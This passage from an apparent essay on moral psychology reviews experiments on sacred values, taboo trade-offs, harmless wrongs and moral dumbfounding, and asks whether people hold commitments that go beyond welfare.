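If this is right, sacred values should have other features besides the refusal itself. Lim and Baron (1997), in *Protected values in Malaysia, Singapore, and the United States*, looked for them among 230 students in the three countries. The students considered 20 actions, such as logging untouched forest and exporting toxic waste to poorer countries. For each one they said that they did not oppose it, that it should not be allowed unless the benefits were great enough, or that it should not be allowed under any circumstances. The last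 answer counted as a sacred value, and students gave it 54.5% of the time. They also agreed or disagreed with further statements about each action:

| Mark | Statement (paraphrased) | Not opposed | Opposed unless benefits are great | Opposed absolutely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insensitivity to quantity | It is worse if twice as many people do it | 43% | 50% | 36% |
| Duties tied to one's own acts | It is wrong to own any investment in a company or government that does it | 34% | 51% | 84% |
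| Denial that a trade-off is needed | People who say anyone needs to do it are only looking after themselves | 60% | 60% | 85% |
| Moral obligation | It would be wrong even where everybody thought it was fine | 40% | 62% | 87% |
| Anger | Thinking about it makes me angry (average, 1 to 7) | 3.3 | 3.3 | 4.3 |

Students in the three countries gave similar shares of absolute answers, but on different issues. For example, 37% of the Americans and 9% of the Singaporeans absolutely opposed banning offensive art.

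Insensitivity to quantity is the least secure of these marks. People whose values are insensitive to quantity think, for example, that destroying a large forest is no worse than destroying a small one. The difference in the table is in the predicted direction but modest, and half of those with ordinary objections also failed to agree that more was worse. Baron (1997), in *Biases in the quantitative measurement of values for public decisions*, argues that people often judge how important a good is without considering how much of it is at stake, whether or not it is sacred to them. Results also depend on the method. *Are Morally Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of Their Choices?* compared two ways of measuring preferences and reproduced the earlier insensitivity with only one of them. Similarly, Bartels (2008) found that people's moral rules affected their approval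 of harmful decisions when they judged each decision alone. When they judged two side by side, their approval depended on the total harm, not on whether the harm was done or allowed.

A question about shares shows most clearly that sacred values can impose duties tied to one's own acts. Suppose a company destroys forests and you can buy its stock. If you don't, somebody else will, and your decision won't affect the price. According to the summary in Baron and Leshner's (2000) *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, people for whom forests are sacred say that you should not buy. They are also less willing than others to destroy one forest to prevent the destruction of several. But in the environmental scenarios of *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects*, people with strong sacred values more often felt obliged to act than forbidden to act. They also gave the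 same answers whether the researchers described outcomes as gains or as losses, while people with few such values did not.

### Three ways to refuse an offer

A refusal can come from at least three different structures of values. Imagine three owners, each with 100 hectares of forest:

- The first gives the forest **strict priority**. She compares how much forest each option would leave standing, and considers money only if the options are equal in that respect.
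- The second gives it a **very large finite weight**. She counts each hectare as worth $10 million.
- The third follows a **rule with a threshold**. She won't fell any trees for less than $500 million. At that price she gives up the rule, however many trees are involved.

| Offer | Strict priority | $10 million per hectare | Rule with a $500 million threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million for 40 hectares | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
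| $50 million for 1 hectare | Refuses | Accepts | Refuses |
| $600 million for 80 hectares | Refuses | Refuses | Accepts |

The first offer doesn't distinguish between the owners. The second identifies the owner with a finite weight, because only her answer depends on how little forest she would lose. The third identifies the owner with a threshold, who accepts $7.5 million per hectare after refusing $50 million for a single hectare. That would be odd if she were putting a price on each hectare. It makes more sense if she objects to felling itself and thinks only a huge benefit can justify it.

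No finite series of offers can prove strict priority, because the owner's threshold could always be higher than the largest offer. Researchers can sometimes disprove it by offering trades in which the loss is small or unlikely. Someone who gives the forest strict priority must refuse even a one-in-ten-million chance of losing one tree, whatever she would gain. She would also have to avoid driving past the forest, because her car might start a fire.

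Economists might describe her as assigning the forest infinite value. Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues doubt that this idea is coherent. One difficulty is that a 1% chance of an infinite loss is as bad as a 99% chance, so she would have no reason to prefer the smaller risk. She can avoid infinite numbers by ranking options with less risk to the forest higher, but she still has to refuse every trade that adds any risk to it.

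Giving a value strict priority also differs from following a rule about one's own acts. Someone whose strict priority is to keep as much forest standing as possible should cut down one tree to stop somebody else from cutting down two, which a rule against felling trees would forbid.

### Taboo trade-offs and how people describe them

The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied how people respond when someone proposes a taboo trade-off, which is an exchange of a sacred value for money or another ordinary good. In *Taboo Trade-offs*, Fiske and Tetlock point out that when people are asked what their children or their loyalty to their country are worth in money, they find the question offensive as well as hard to answer.

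In two of the five studies in Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues' *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), people responded with moral outrage and "moral cleansing" to trade-offs that put a price on sacred values. People direct outrage at whoever proposes or makes the trade, and they cleanse themselves by reaffirming their own commitment after having to think about it. Merely considering a trade can be enough to provoke these reactions because, according to a passage quoted in the blog post *Tetlock the Prophet*, people try to protect both their private selves and their public identities from contamination by impure thoughts as well as impure deeds. A manager who spends a week working out whether a child's life is worth the hospital's money may therefore cause outrage even if he decides to save the child.

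None of the three owners in the example would need to react with outrage. Even the owner who gives one value strict priority only has to say no, which she could do politely. The outrage suggests that people treat willingness to make the comparison as a sign of bad character, much as we would think less of a friend who asked how much money he would need to betray us.

Yet the same people often go along with violations of sacred values that are presented as routine or tragic trade-offs, according to Tetlock's *Thinking the unthinkable* (2003). A routine trade-off sets one ordinary good against another, and a tragic one sets two sacred values against each other. Refusing to pay for a child's transplant in order to save money is a taboo trade-off, but refusing in order to treat ten other children is a tragic one, even though the hospital's accounts might look the same in both cases.

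Organ sales are a good example. According to the blog post *Tetlock and Taboo*, 90% of respondents to one of Tetlock's surveys opposed markets for organs and for adoption. Di Battista and colleagues cite research in which apparently absolute opposition to organ sales fell substantially once researchers stressed that the sales would save many lives.

The opposition may still have been serious, because telling people that a market would save lives gives them a reason to change their minds as well as a new description. Someone with a threshold may have relented because the benefit was larger than she had realised, and someone who holds life sacred may have seen for the first time that her values conflicted. The change would be more worrying if people reversed their answers when only the label was different. They would then be reacting to the wording, and neither answer would be a reliable guide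 to what they value.

### Offers of money in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict

Most early participants in this research were American students considering trades they would never face. In *Reframing Sacred Values*, Atran and Axelrod contrast these self-recruited students with people surveyed at random within the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007) reports the main experiments with people in the conflict, who included 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Islamic Jihad.

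All the participants opposed the compromises. The researchers called those who would reject a compromise no matter how much it benefited their people "moral absolutists". By this definition, 46% of the settlers were absolutists about giving up any of the Land of Israel, 54% of the students were absolutists about both Jerusalem and the refugees' right of return, and roughly four in five refugees were absolutists about the right of return.

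Each participant responded to one of three versions of a peace deal, chosen at random. In one experiment with settlers the versions were:

- **The plain deal.** Israel would give up 99% of the West Bank and absorb no refugees, and there would be two states.
- **The deal with an added incentive.** The United States would also give Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years.
- **The deal with a symbolic concession.** There would be no money, but the Palestinians would give up their claims to a right of return, which is sacred to them.

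Since the plain deal already said that Israel would absorb no refugees, the concession in the last version gave the settlers nothing material. Other experiments used the same design. In one, students considered giving up Palestinian sovereignty over East Jerusalem, with or without a payment to each Palestinian family of $1,000 a year for ten years. Two others offered a life of peace and prosperity instead of money.

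Participants who were not absolutists were less angry about the improved deal and less supportive of violence against it, as an economist would expect. The absolutists became angrier and more supportive of violence. Ginges and colleagues found this reversal in all three populations.

Symbolic concessions had the opposite effect on the absolutists. Compared with the plain deal, they multiplied the odds of intense anger and disgust among students by 0.52, the odds of intense support for violence among settlers by 0.25, and the odds of feeling joy on hearing of a suicide attack among refugees by 0.52. The difference in settlers' average support for violence was only borderline. If 20% of a group had reacted strongly to the plain deal, a ratio of 0.52 would reduce this to about 11%, and a ratio of 0.25 to about 6%.

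None of the three structures predicts this. If the absolutists gave their land strict priority, the money should have made no difference, and if they gave it a large finite weight, the money should have helped a little. If they had a threshold, they should have either ignored the money or accepted it. The offer must have changed what the deal meant to them, from a painful compromise to a sale.

The absolutists' reasons may still have had something to do with welfare. An offer of money may humiliate people by implying that they can be bought, and humiliation makes their lives worse. An apology or a renounced claim may restore their dignity. The researchers did rule out the explanation that symbolic concessions work by making peace seem more achievable. Participants who read about such concessions were no more confident that the deal would succeed.

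Participants knew the deals were hypothetical. They also weren't randomly assigned to be absolutists, so the absolutists may have differed from the others in how much they distrusted the other side or American promises. These differences can't explain why absolutists who were offered money were angrier than absolutists who saw the plain deal, because the two versions were randomly assigned. But they may explain why the money affected absolutists and non-absolutists differently. *What Sustains Wars*, a later review of research on willingness to fight, still concludes that trying to buy off committed adversaries could backfire, but allows that struggles for power and resources may also involve a lot of calculation.

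### Selling a signed statement

Researchers can't offer people money to kill somebody, so in *The price of your soul* (2012), Berns, Bell and colleagues paid participants to sign statements instead. The study had 43 participants, 32 of whom were in a brain scanner for most of it. They first chose between the two opposite statements in each of 62 pairs. One pair was "You are a dog person" and "You are a cat person", while another was about whether they were willing to kill an innocent human being. Then they learned that they could sell their answers. At the end they would have to sign a document that listed their chosen statements, with each one they had sold replaced by its opposite.

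To sell an answer, a participant named a price from $1 to $100 and rolled dice for a number in the same range. If the roll was higher than her price, she sold the answer and was credited with the amount rolled. This method gives people a reason to name the lowest price they would accept, because their price determines whether they sell but not how much they receive. Participants could also keep any answer out of the auction, and Berns and colleagues classified the withheld answers as sacred.

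On average, participants offered to sell 58.6% of their answers, though individuals ranged from 8% to 100%. Most either asked for $1 or refused to name a price, with few in between. Hardly anyone would sell their answers to statements about the sanctity of human life, especially the lives of children. When Berns and colleagues asked for reasons 6 to 14 months later, people said they had decided between right and wrong for 73% of the answers they had refused to sell, compared with 28% of the others.

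Participants turned down real money, but only a small amount, because they received the average of their results over all the items rather than the total. If unsold items counted as zero, selling one answer for the full $100 would have added about $1.60 to a participant's pay. Berns and colleagues acknowledge that someone who opted out may just have found the offer too low. Signing also didn't commit participants to any action, so the study measured how much money they would accept to sign a false statement about themselves. Someone might refuse because she values honesty, even if she would give up the belief for a larger sum.

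When people read statements they later refused to sell, the brain scans showed more activity in the left temporoparietal junction and the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex. Earlier research had associated the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex with retrieving rules from memory. Berns and colleagues took this as evidence that people process sacred values as rules, not as costs and benefits. As with Greene's trolley scans, it is risky to infer a type of reasoning from an active region. Even if people were retrieving rules, they may have adopted those rules for their benefits.

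In later imaging studies, researchers asked men how willing they were to fight and die for their values. Pretus, Hamid and colleagues (2018), in *Neural and Behavioral Correlates of Sacred Values and Vulnerability to Violent Extremism*, scanned 38 young Moroccan men in the province of Barcelona, selected for their willingness to support or join in violence for jihadist causes. These men were more willing to fight for sacred values than for others. Hamid, Pretus and colleagues (2019), in *Neuroimaging 'will to fight' for sacred values*, scanned 30 Pakistani men in the same province who supported a militant group, without a comparison group. Brain regions associated with weighing the downsides of a choice were less active when these men considered sacred values. The samples are too small and unusual for us to learn much from them about how a forest owner thinks when she turns down a timber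 company.

### How absolute the refusals are

People may call a value absolute because they haven't tried to think of exceptions. Baron and Leshner tested this in seven experiments. In the first, an interviewer read 50 students 13 situations, including cutting down an old-growth forest and building a water system with lead pipes. For each, the students said whether the action was never acceptable, no matter how great the benefits, or acceptable if the benefits were great enough. They gave the absolute answer 57% of the time. The interviewer then asked them to think of benefits that would make those actions acceptable, and invited them to change their answers.

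Students came up with such a benefit for 53% of their absolute answers. For the forest, where 58% had given the absolute answer, they did so 69% of the time. But they usually kept their original answer even after thinking of an exception. Overall, they withdrew only about 10% of their absolute answers when asked directly to find exceptions. Baron and Leshner's description of sacred values as "strong opinions, weakly held" therefore seems too strong for this result. However, a student who thought of a possible benefit and still said "never" was being inconsistent, unless she thought the benefit would not really be enough.

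The challenge had a larger effect in the fourth experiment, where thinking about exceptions to particular items reduced absolute answers to those items from 48% to 34% but hardly changed answers to the other items. When people with an absolute answer thought of a benefit, they usually described a tragic trade-off rather than a price in money. In 20 of 33 cases, the benefit was of the same kind as the loss, such as saving many species by sacrificing a few.

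In *Protected Values, Range Effects, Guilt, and Tradeoff Difficulty in Moral Decision Making*, Poliquin showed 76 adults specific trades, such as 100 factory jobs against four species. When asked only to accept or reject a trade, they contradicted 17% of their earlier absolute answers. When asked what amount would make the trade acceptable, with the option to say that no amount would, they contradicted only 3%. The second question may have reminded people of their principles, or the first may have made refusing seem unhelpful.

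Small probabilities are a more serious problem for claims of strict priority. In Baron and Leshner's sixth experiment, 49 people decided whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat that might cause harm, such as driving a wild plant to extinction. Separately, they said whether they would accept the wheat if the probability of harm was low enough, or only if there was no harm. In cases where they demanded no harm or rejected the wheat outright, they still approved it 43% of the time when the benefit was certain and the chance of harm was one in ten million, and 7.5% of the time when the chance of harm was one in ten. In the other cases, the figures were 86% and 34%.

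People might treat one in ten million as zero, so the last experiment also varied the amount of harm, from one occurrence to 125. The number of occurrences affected approval about as much among people with absolute answers as among other people, which suggests that those with absolute answers did not care only about whether a violation occurred. They approved more than half the time when there was a one-in-ten-million chance of a single occurrence, such as the clear-cutting of one square mile of forest.

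These results suggest that many people who say "never" do not give the value strict priority. They may instead give it a large but finite weight, or follow a rule that they apply only to harms above a certain size and likelihood. Baron and Leshner suggest that researchers could measure trade-offs for small risks and extrapolate to larger ones. This would be reasonable if people use a finite weight, but it could be badly wrong if they follow a rule, because someone who ignores a negligible risk to the forest has not set a price per hectare. More than half of the absolute answers about the wheat were still followed by refusal at the lowest risk, though some of these people may have doubted the stated odds, as respondents to trolley cases do.

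The refusals also don't look like a bargaining tactic. Lim and Baron asked students whether it is all right to exaggerate one's opposition in public discussion. The students agreed in 50% of the cases where their opposition was absolute and 43% where it was not. The difference went the other way for nine of the 20 actions, so exaggeration can't be the main source of absolute answers. The values also lasted. In Berns and colleagues' follow-up months later, 28 of the participants they had scanned chose again between the same statements, and 96.4% of their choices on the values they had refused to sell were unchanged. Their choices on other values were less stable. The follow-up did not repeat the auction, so it doesn't show whether they would still have refused to sell these values.

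### From refusing a trade to a non-welfare commitment

An owner has refused every offer for her forest. The argument that she therefore holds a non-welfare commitment runs as follows:

1. She understood the offers and refused them sincerely.
2. She did not think that accepting would do harm that outweighed the benefits.
3. She was not refusing in order to protect some particular person or animal.
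4. She would still feel bound to refuse if a general practice of refusing such offers did no good.
5. So she upholds a value that does not depend on anyone's being better off.

This argument doesn't depend on whether she would also refuse a larger offer. A person can care about a forest for its own sake and still give it up to cure malaria. Baron and Leshner's evidence that people sometimes give up their refusals therefore counts against strict priority, not against non-welfare commitments. A person can also give something strict priority without having a non-welfare commitment. A father who would never trade his daughter's health for money may refuse entirely for the sake of her welfare.

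The evidence for the first premise is fairly good, given what Lim and Baron found about exaggeration and how angry people become. The second premise is doubtful in many of the studies. The settlers may have expected that giving up land would lead to Israeli deaths, whatever the United States paid. In the wheat experiment, people said in a quarter of the cases that allowing the wheat could start a slippery slope to unacceptable decisions, which is a worry about consequences.

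Most situations in these studies also do not satisfy the third premise. In Baron and Leshner's first experiment, students were most often absolute in opposing the dumping of rubbish in a river (90%), lead in the water supply (88%) and the exposure of steelworkers to hazardous chemicals (80%), all of which can make people ill. Being absolute does not make these refusals evidence of values beyond welfare.

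A little evidence supports the fourth premise. In their second experiment, Baron and Leshner let people answer that an action's benefits might sometimes be great enough to justify it, but that people should never do it because they can't recognise those situations. Someone who values a rule for its good effects could well choose this answer. People chose it only 9% of the time, and 38% of the time they said they couldn't imagine any situation in which the action was acceptable. But there are other ways to value a rule for its effects, and people who can't imagine an exception may not know why.

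The question about shares in a logging company avoids several of these problems. If you don't buy the shares, someone else will, and the same trees will fall and the same birds will lose their nests. Your choice can affect only the finances and feelings of the two buyers. Someone who says it would be wrong for you to buy can't be trying to protect the forest, and has no obvious victim in mind. Any shame she expects you to feel would depend, like a warm glow, on your already thinking it wrong to profit from the felling. She may still doubt that refusing to buy has no effect, since boycotts sometimes work. Researchers could test this by asking what she thinks would happen to the company, and by offering her a real share on the same terms.

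## Harmless wrongs: condemnation without a victim

Psychologists have also used stories about acts that offend people but hurt nobody to look for non-welfare commitments. In one story, a dying woman asks her son to visit her grave every week. He loves her and promises to, but after her death he is too busy and doesn't go. Researchers ask whether he did wrong and why, and whether he hurt anyone.

A respondent who condemns the son holds a non-welfare commitment if she is making a moral judgement, believes that breaking the promise neither hurt anyone nor risked doing so, and doesn't value promise-keeping only for the good it generally does. Most of the dispute about these stories is over what respondents really believe about harm.

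### Five stories in three cities

The stories grew out of a disagreement about what people count as moral. The psychologist Elliot Turiel argued that people everywhere reserve moral condemnation for harm, injustice and violations of rights, and treat other rules, such as those about school uniforms, as local conventions. But the anthropologist Richard Shweder and colleagues had found that people in the Indian town of Bhubaneswar treated rules about food and clothing, including one that widows must not eat fish, as universal obligations. Turiel and colleagues replied that these people did see a victim, because they believed that fish arouses a widow's sexual appetite and that she would offend her dead husband's spirit by acting on it.

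In *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?*, Haidt, Koller and Dias (1993) therefore asked respondents directly whether each act hurt anyone. They interviewed 360 people in Philadelphia and two Brazilian cities, Recife in the poor north-east and Porto Alegre in the richer south. In each city they chose 30 adults and 30 children from each of two social classes. The higher-class adults were university students. Besides the story about the promise, respondents heard about a woman who cuts up her old national flag to clean her bathroom, a family that eats its dog after a car has killed it, and a brother and sister who secretly kiss. Adults also heard about a man who has sex with a dead chicken before cooking and eating it.

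Two of the questions helped separate moral judgement from dislike. Interviewers asked whether anyone should stop or punish the person, and whether it would be all right for the act to be common in one country and unknown in another. Someone who calls the custom bad even in a country where it is common is doing more than reporting local manners. The table shows how often adults gave the condemning answer, averaged over the five stories. The last column counts only cases where the respondent had said that the act hurt nobody but that seeing it would bother them.

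| Adults | Stop or punish | Bad custom anywhere | Bad custom anywhere, though it hurts nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recife, lower class | 63% | 70% | 76% |
| Recife, students | 35% | 26% | 33% |
| Porto Alegre, lower class | 57% | 64% | 79% |
| Porto Alegre, students | 34% | 29% | 28% |
| Philadelphia, lower class | 63% | 63% | 60% |
| Philadelphia, students | 19% | 14% | 10% |

Class made a bigger difference than country. The students in Philadelphia answered more like Brazilian students than like poorer people in their own city. Among adults, the differences between cities were statistically significant only in the last column. Class coincided with race in Philadelphia, where all the students were white and all the lower-class adults were Black, but the class difference was also large in Porto Alegre, where every respondent was white.

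The last column averages 47%, which is fairly direct evidence that people condemn acts they say are harmless. The evidence is weaker because the question about other countries doesn't pick out only moral judgements. Among lower-class children in Recife, 80% also said that eating with one's hands was a bad custom anywhere. Adults of the same city and class made more of a distinction, with 37% saying this about eating with one's hands and 70% about the offensive stories.

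The story about the promise comes closest to the standard example of a non-welfare commitment. Across the six groups, 42% of adults said that breaking such promises was a bad custom anywhere. The share ranged from 20% of the Philadelphia students to 87% of lower-class adults in Recife. Only 34% of adults mentioned any possible harm. Most of these thought the son might feel guilty, while 11% of all the adults mentioned somebody else, usually the mother's spirit. So at least 8% condemned the broken promise without naming a victim, and the true figure is probably higher. Like a warm glow, the guilt doesn't explain much of the condemnation, because it presupposes that breaking the promise was wrong. The most common reason people gave for their verdict was simply that he broke his promise. Haidt and colleagues could not tell whether this expressed respect for agreements, a duty to one's family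 or a rule learned in childhood.

They also compared how well two questions predicted whether someone would call a custom bad anywhere. In the four mostly permissive groups (the three student groups and the higher-class children in Philadelphia), the answer to "is anyone hurt?" matched the verdict 66% of the time, and the answer to "would it bother you?" matched it 55% of the time. In the seven groups that mostly condemned the acts, the figures were 56% and 70%, so whether an act would bother people predicted their verdict better than whether they thought it hurt anyone.

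### Julie and Mark

In 2000, Haidt, Björklund and Murphy went further by having an interviewer argue with respondents. They told 31 undergraduates at the University of Virginia about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister at college who decide to have sex once while on holiday. The siblings use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. When students said the siblings had done wrong, the interviewer challenged their reasons. If a student mentioned birth defects, the interviewer could point to the contraception.

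Few students changed their minds. The share who said the siblings' behaviour was acceptable rose from 20% at the start to 32% at the end. Many of the others eventually said they couldn't explain why it was wrong but just knew it was. Haidt and colleagues called this "moral dumbfounding", and Haidt took it as evidence that people judge by a flash of revulsion and look for reasons afterwards.

Dumbfounding would be ambiguous evidence for a non-welfare commitment. If a student keeps her verdict after giving up every reason that concerns harm, she may not have based it on harm. But she may not have based it on any other principle either, and if it rests only on revulsion, she might reject it on reflection.

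The original study never appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, and nobody had directly replicated it when McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2017) tried to measure the effect in *Searching for moral dumbfounding*. In two of their samples that answered on a computer, they classed 20% and 16% of people as dumbfounded, or 32% and 24% if they also counted bare declarations such as "it's just wrong". *Just wrong?* (McHugh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports dumbfounding in Chinese and Indian samples as well. So the effect isn't limited to American students, but it seems much less common than the original interviews suggested.

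There is also some evidence that people's moral judgements don't depend on having reasons ready. According to *Moral Dumbfounding*, a page of course notes, Haidt and Björklund reported in 2008 that a distracting task made people more dumbfounded without changing their judgements.

### Whether anyone believes the happy ending

Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, suspected that the students had a good reason all along, namely that they didn't believe the story. The researchers first asked 24 undergraduates to rate how believable the story's claims were, from 0 to 100. The average rating was 83 for the claim that the siblings would keep their secret, but only 25 for the claim that their relationship would not suffer and 20 for the claim that there would be no bad consequences for them or those close to them.

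In a second study, they repeated the interview with 28 students, 21 of whom condemned the siblings. The interviewer told 19 of these that it was "a given that no harm has occurred or will occur". None of the 19 changed their verdict, though most withdrew reasons they had given earlier. Fifteen of the 21 said at some point that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong, which made them dumbfounded by the usual criteria. Yet at the end all 21 said they could not believe that there would be no bad consequences. When the interviewer pointed out the inconsistency, most explained that they had felt under pressure or thought they had to answer as if there were no harm.

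Someone who accepts the happy ending can still condemn the siblings for taking a risk. Twelve of the 21 chose the reason that the act could have harmed the siblings emotionally. This reason is about welfare, and it holds even when the story ends well. We condemn drunk drivers who get home safely on the same grounds.

In the third study, Royzman and colleagues tried to count the people who were really dumbfounded. They asked 53 students for their verdict, and four weeks later asked whether they believed the story was harmless and whether violating a moral norm for fun is wrong even if it harms no one. Only 14 students both believed the siblings' act was harmless and thought harmless violations are acceptable. Four of the 14 had still condemned the siblings. In interviews, one of the four withdrew her verdict, one gave up the principle, and one explained that he had only been describing the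 prevailing norm. That left one dumbfounded student out of 53.

This is a serious objection to claims about dumbfounding, but it is less informative about non-welfare commitments. The count excluded anyone who thought that violating a norm is wrong even when it harms no one, because such people have a reason for their verdict. They were 42% of the sample, and they are the people to study when looking for non-welfare commitments. When the researchers asked them to justify this principle, however, about 71% appealed to its consequences for people in general. Those respondents resemble the forest owner who keeps promises because promise-keeping usually does good. The remaining answers might reflect a commitment that goes beyond welfare, though they came from only a few students.

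McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2020) replied in *Reasons or Rationalisations* that agreeing with a reason doesn't show that a person's judgement is based on it. Suppose Pat turns down a swim because it is too much effort, and a friend adds that the beach will be crowded. Pat agrees, but the crowd wasn't why he said no. Similarly, people who have already condemned the siblings may accept any reason listed on a questionnaire.

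They tested this with 110 people, 20 of whom chose the answer "It's wrong but I can't think of a reason". When they excluded everyone who endorsed a reason about harm or norms, as Royzman and colleagues had done, 14 people were left and none were dumbfounded. But the same rule excluded 12 of the 22 people who saw nothing wrong with the siblings' behaviour. These 12 had endorsed a reason for condemning the siblings but did not condemn them, so endorsing a reason is a poor guide to what people base their verdicts on. When the researchers excluded only people who had also written the reason down in their own words, 52 were left and eight of them were dumbfounded.

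Eight people out of 110 is a small share, and someone who doesn't write down a reason may still have one that she finds hard to express. Uhlmann and Zhu found that people were more often dumbfounded about a harmless but offensive act than about a harmful one, but significantly less often when they had to justify their judgement of the person who did it. Someone may struggle to say what is wrong with using a dead chicken for sex but easily say what she thinks of a man who would do it. If she thinks he is likely to hurt somebody one day, her verdict is partly about welfare.

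### A victim in every wrong

A more ambitious reply is that no one condemns an act without seeing a victim. In their theory of dyadic morality, Gray, Young and Waytz (2012) proposed that people understand every moral wrong through a mental template of two minds, an agent who acts intentionally and a patient who suffers, and that people who see a wrong without a patient fill one in.

Gray, Schein and Ward (2014) tested whether people see harm in supposedly victimless acts, such as having sex with a corpse or covering a Bible with faeces. As McHugh and colleagues describe the results, people implicitly perceived harm in them. They were especially likely to see victims when they had to answer quickly, which counts against the idea that people invent victims only when asked to justify themselves. In *The Theory of Dyadic Morality* (2017), Schein and Gray deny that intuitive harmless wrongs exist.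 They accept that people hold many different values, but think these values lead to condemnation by affecting what people see as harmful.

The theory helps explain some real disagreements. SPSP's *Making Sense of Moral Disagreement*, an essay by proponents of the theory, describes a Southern Baptist preacher who thanked them for recognising that his congregation opposed gay marriage because they thought it harmful. A liberal might have assumed that the congregation cared only about purity. The congregation could still be wrong about the harm, but that would be a mistake about welfare rather than a value beyond it.

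Critics have attacked the theory for explaining too little and for being too flexible. Pizarro and Tannenbaum, in *Mindless, Harmless, and Blameworthy*, argue that an agent and a victim may not be enough to account for several findings about moral judgement. In another essay published by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, defenders of moral foundations theory accuse Gray and his colleagues of switching between a strong claim about harm and a weak one in which harm can be personal, institutional or even spiritual.

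This objection matters a great deal for studying non-welfare commitments. In the 1993 interviews, 12% of adults named a victim other than the woman who cut up her flag, usually "the country". Some said she had harmed the flag itself. A flag has no welfare, and harm to a country need not make any of its citizens worse off. If researchers count these answers as perceived harm, they can confirm that people see harm in every wrong without showing that all condemnation is about welfare. Using "harm" this broadly obscures whether people have non-welfare commitments, as using "desire" does when philosophers define welfare as getting whatever one wants.

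### Which comes first, the harm or the wrong

Haidt and colleagues suggested in 1993 that thinking an act harmful can lead people to condemn it, and that condemning it can also lead them to think it harmful. One child who condemned the woman with the flag struggled to say why, then suggested that the rags might block the drain, which was probably not the original objection. Royzman and colleagues concede that some of their students may have expected the siblings to suffer because they thought them guilty. In Schein and Gray's theory, the two processes reinforce each other in a loop.

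If people condemn an act before they come to expect harm from it, Royzman and colleagues' exclusions remove the wrong people, such as someone who condemns the siblings on principle and only later expects them to suffer for it. Counting only people who call an act harmless would therefore understate how many have a non-welfare objection. But this doesn't prove that such people are common, because the initial condemnation could have come from a quick impression of harm.

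The existing evidence doesn't settle whether people see harm before or after they condemn an act. The 24 students who rated the story's claims hadn't had to give a moral verdict first, but they may have formed one while reading. People see victims quickly, but that doesn't show that they see them before condemning the act. In the third study, condemnation correlated at 0.60 with doubts about the siblings' relationship and at 0.30 with disgust, and only the doubts still predicted condemnation when the researchers accounted for both. However, they measured the doubts four weeks after the verdict, so the verdict could have caused them. The interviews couldn't show what happens when people stop believing in the harm, because the interviewer never convinced those who condemned the siblings that there was none.

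Researchers could learn more by varying harm and offensiveness independently, which the 1993 stories didn't do. Their clearly harmful story, about a girl who pushes a boy off a swing, had nothing disgusting or disrespectful in it, while the disgusting and disrespectful stories were meant to have no victim, so comparing them can't separate the effect of harm from the effect of offence. The third study of Julie and Mark measured disgust and beliefs about harm without varying either.

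The promise at the graveside would be a better starting point than incest, because readers find its harmlessness easier to believe. Researchers could randomly assign people to four versions:

| | Son promised to visit | Son never promised |
|---|---|---|
| **Nobody suffers** | He stops visiting; no relative knows or minds | He stops visiting; no relative knows or minds |
| **Somebody suffers** | He stops visiting; his lonely aunt, who relied on meeting him there, is distressed | He stops visiting; his lonely aunt, who relied on meeting him there, is distressed |

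Half the participants in each group would say how wrong the son's behaviour was, and the other half would say who they thought had suffered or might have suffered, including the mother's spirit. Neither answer could then influence the other. If condemnation depends only on perceived harm, the promise should increase it only to the extent that it makes people perceive more suffering. If people condemn the broken promise much more but perceive no more suffering, perceived harm can't explain the difference. If the promise increases both, it remains unclear which came first, and researchers would need to give some participants convincing evidence that nobody suffered and see whether they condemn the son less.

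Researchers would need to pay particular attention to religious belief, because a believer may think that the son has harmed his mother's soul or his own, or that he has disobeyed God, which need not harm anyone. Henderson's (2024) master's thesis, *Impact of Religiosity on Moral Dumbfounding*, examines how religiosity relates to people's ability to justify their verdicts. Researchers would also have to ask believers whether the act would still be wrong if it harmed no soul, and ask everyone whether a promise to the dead would still bind people if the practice of keeping such promises comforted nobody who was dying.

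## Choices that set fairness, desert and nature against welfare

In the graveside story, the son would have needed an hour or two a week to keep his promise to his dead mother. Other principles require larger sacrifices. A fair division may leave less for people to share, and a ban on paying organ donors may leave patients without a transplant. When researchers state such a loss and vary its size, they can find out whether people hold a principle and how much welfare they will give up for it.

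### Dividing fruit by needs and by tastes

Yaari and Bar-Hillel (1984), in *On dividing justly*, asked people how to divide 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados justly between two men, Jones and Smith. In one version, doctors have found that Jones's body gets 100 milligrammes of "vitamin F" from each grapefruit and none from avocados, while Smith's gets 50 milligrammes from each grapefruit and each avocado. The men want the fruit only for the vitamin, and they can't trade afterwards.

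In another version, the same numbers represent tastes. Jones will pay up to $1.00 a pound for grapefruit but detests avocados, and Smith will pay up to $0.50 a pound for either. The two men are in the same tax bracket, so a difference in income doesn't explain why Jones will pay more for grapefruit.

The table shows the five divisions offered. Benefits are in milligrammes for the needs version and in cents for the tastes version, where the figures assume that each fruit weighs a pound.

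| Jones gets | Smith gets | Jones's benefit | Smith's benefit | Total | Chosen, needs | Chosen, tastes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 grapefruit, 6 avocados | 6 grapefruit, 6 avocados | 600 | 600 | 1,200 | 8% | 9% |
| 6 grapefruit | 6 grapefruit, 12 avocados | 600 | 900 | 1,500 | 0% | 4% |
| 8 grapefruit | 4 grapefruit, 12 avocados | 800 | 800 | 1,600 | 82% | 28% |
| 9 grapefruit | 3 grapefruit, 12 avocados | 900 | 750 | 1,650 | 8% | 24% |
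| 12 grapefruit | 12 avocados | 1,200 | 600 | 1,800 | 2% | 35% |

Of the 163 people who read about needs, 82% chose the division that gave each man 800 milligrammes, although giving Jones all the grapefruit would have produced 200 more in total. Only 28% of the 122 people who read about tastes chose this equal division, and the most common choice among them was the division with the largest total.

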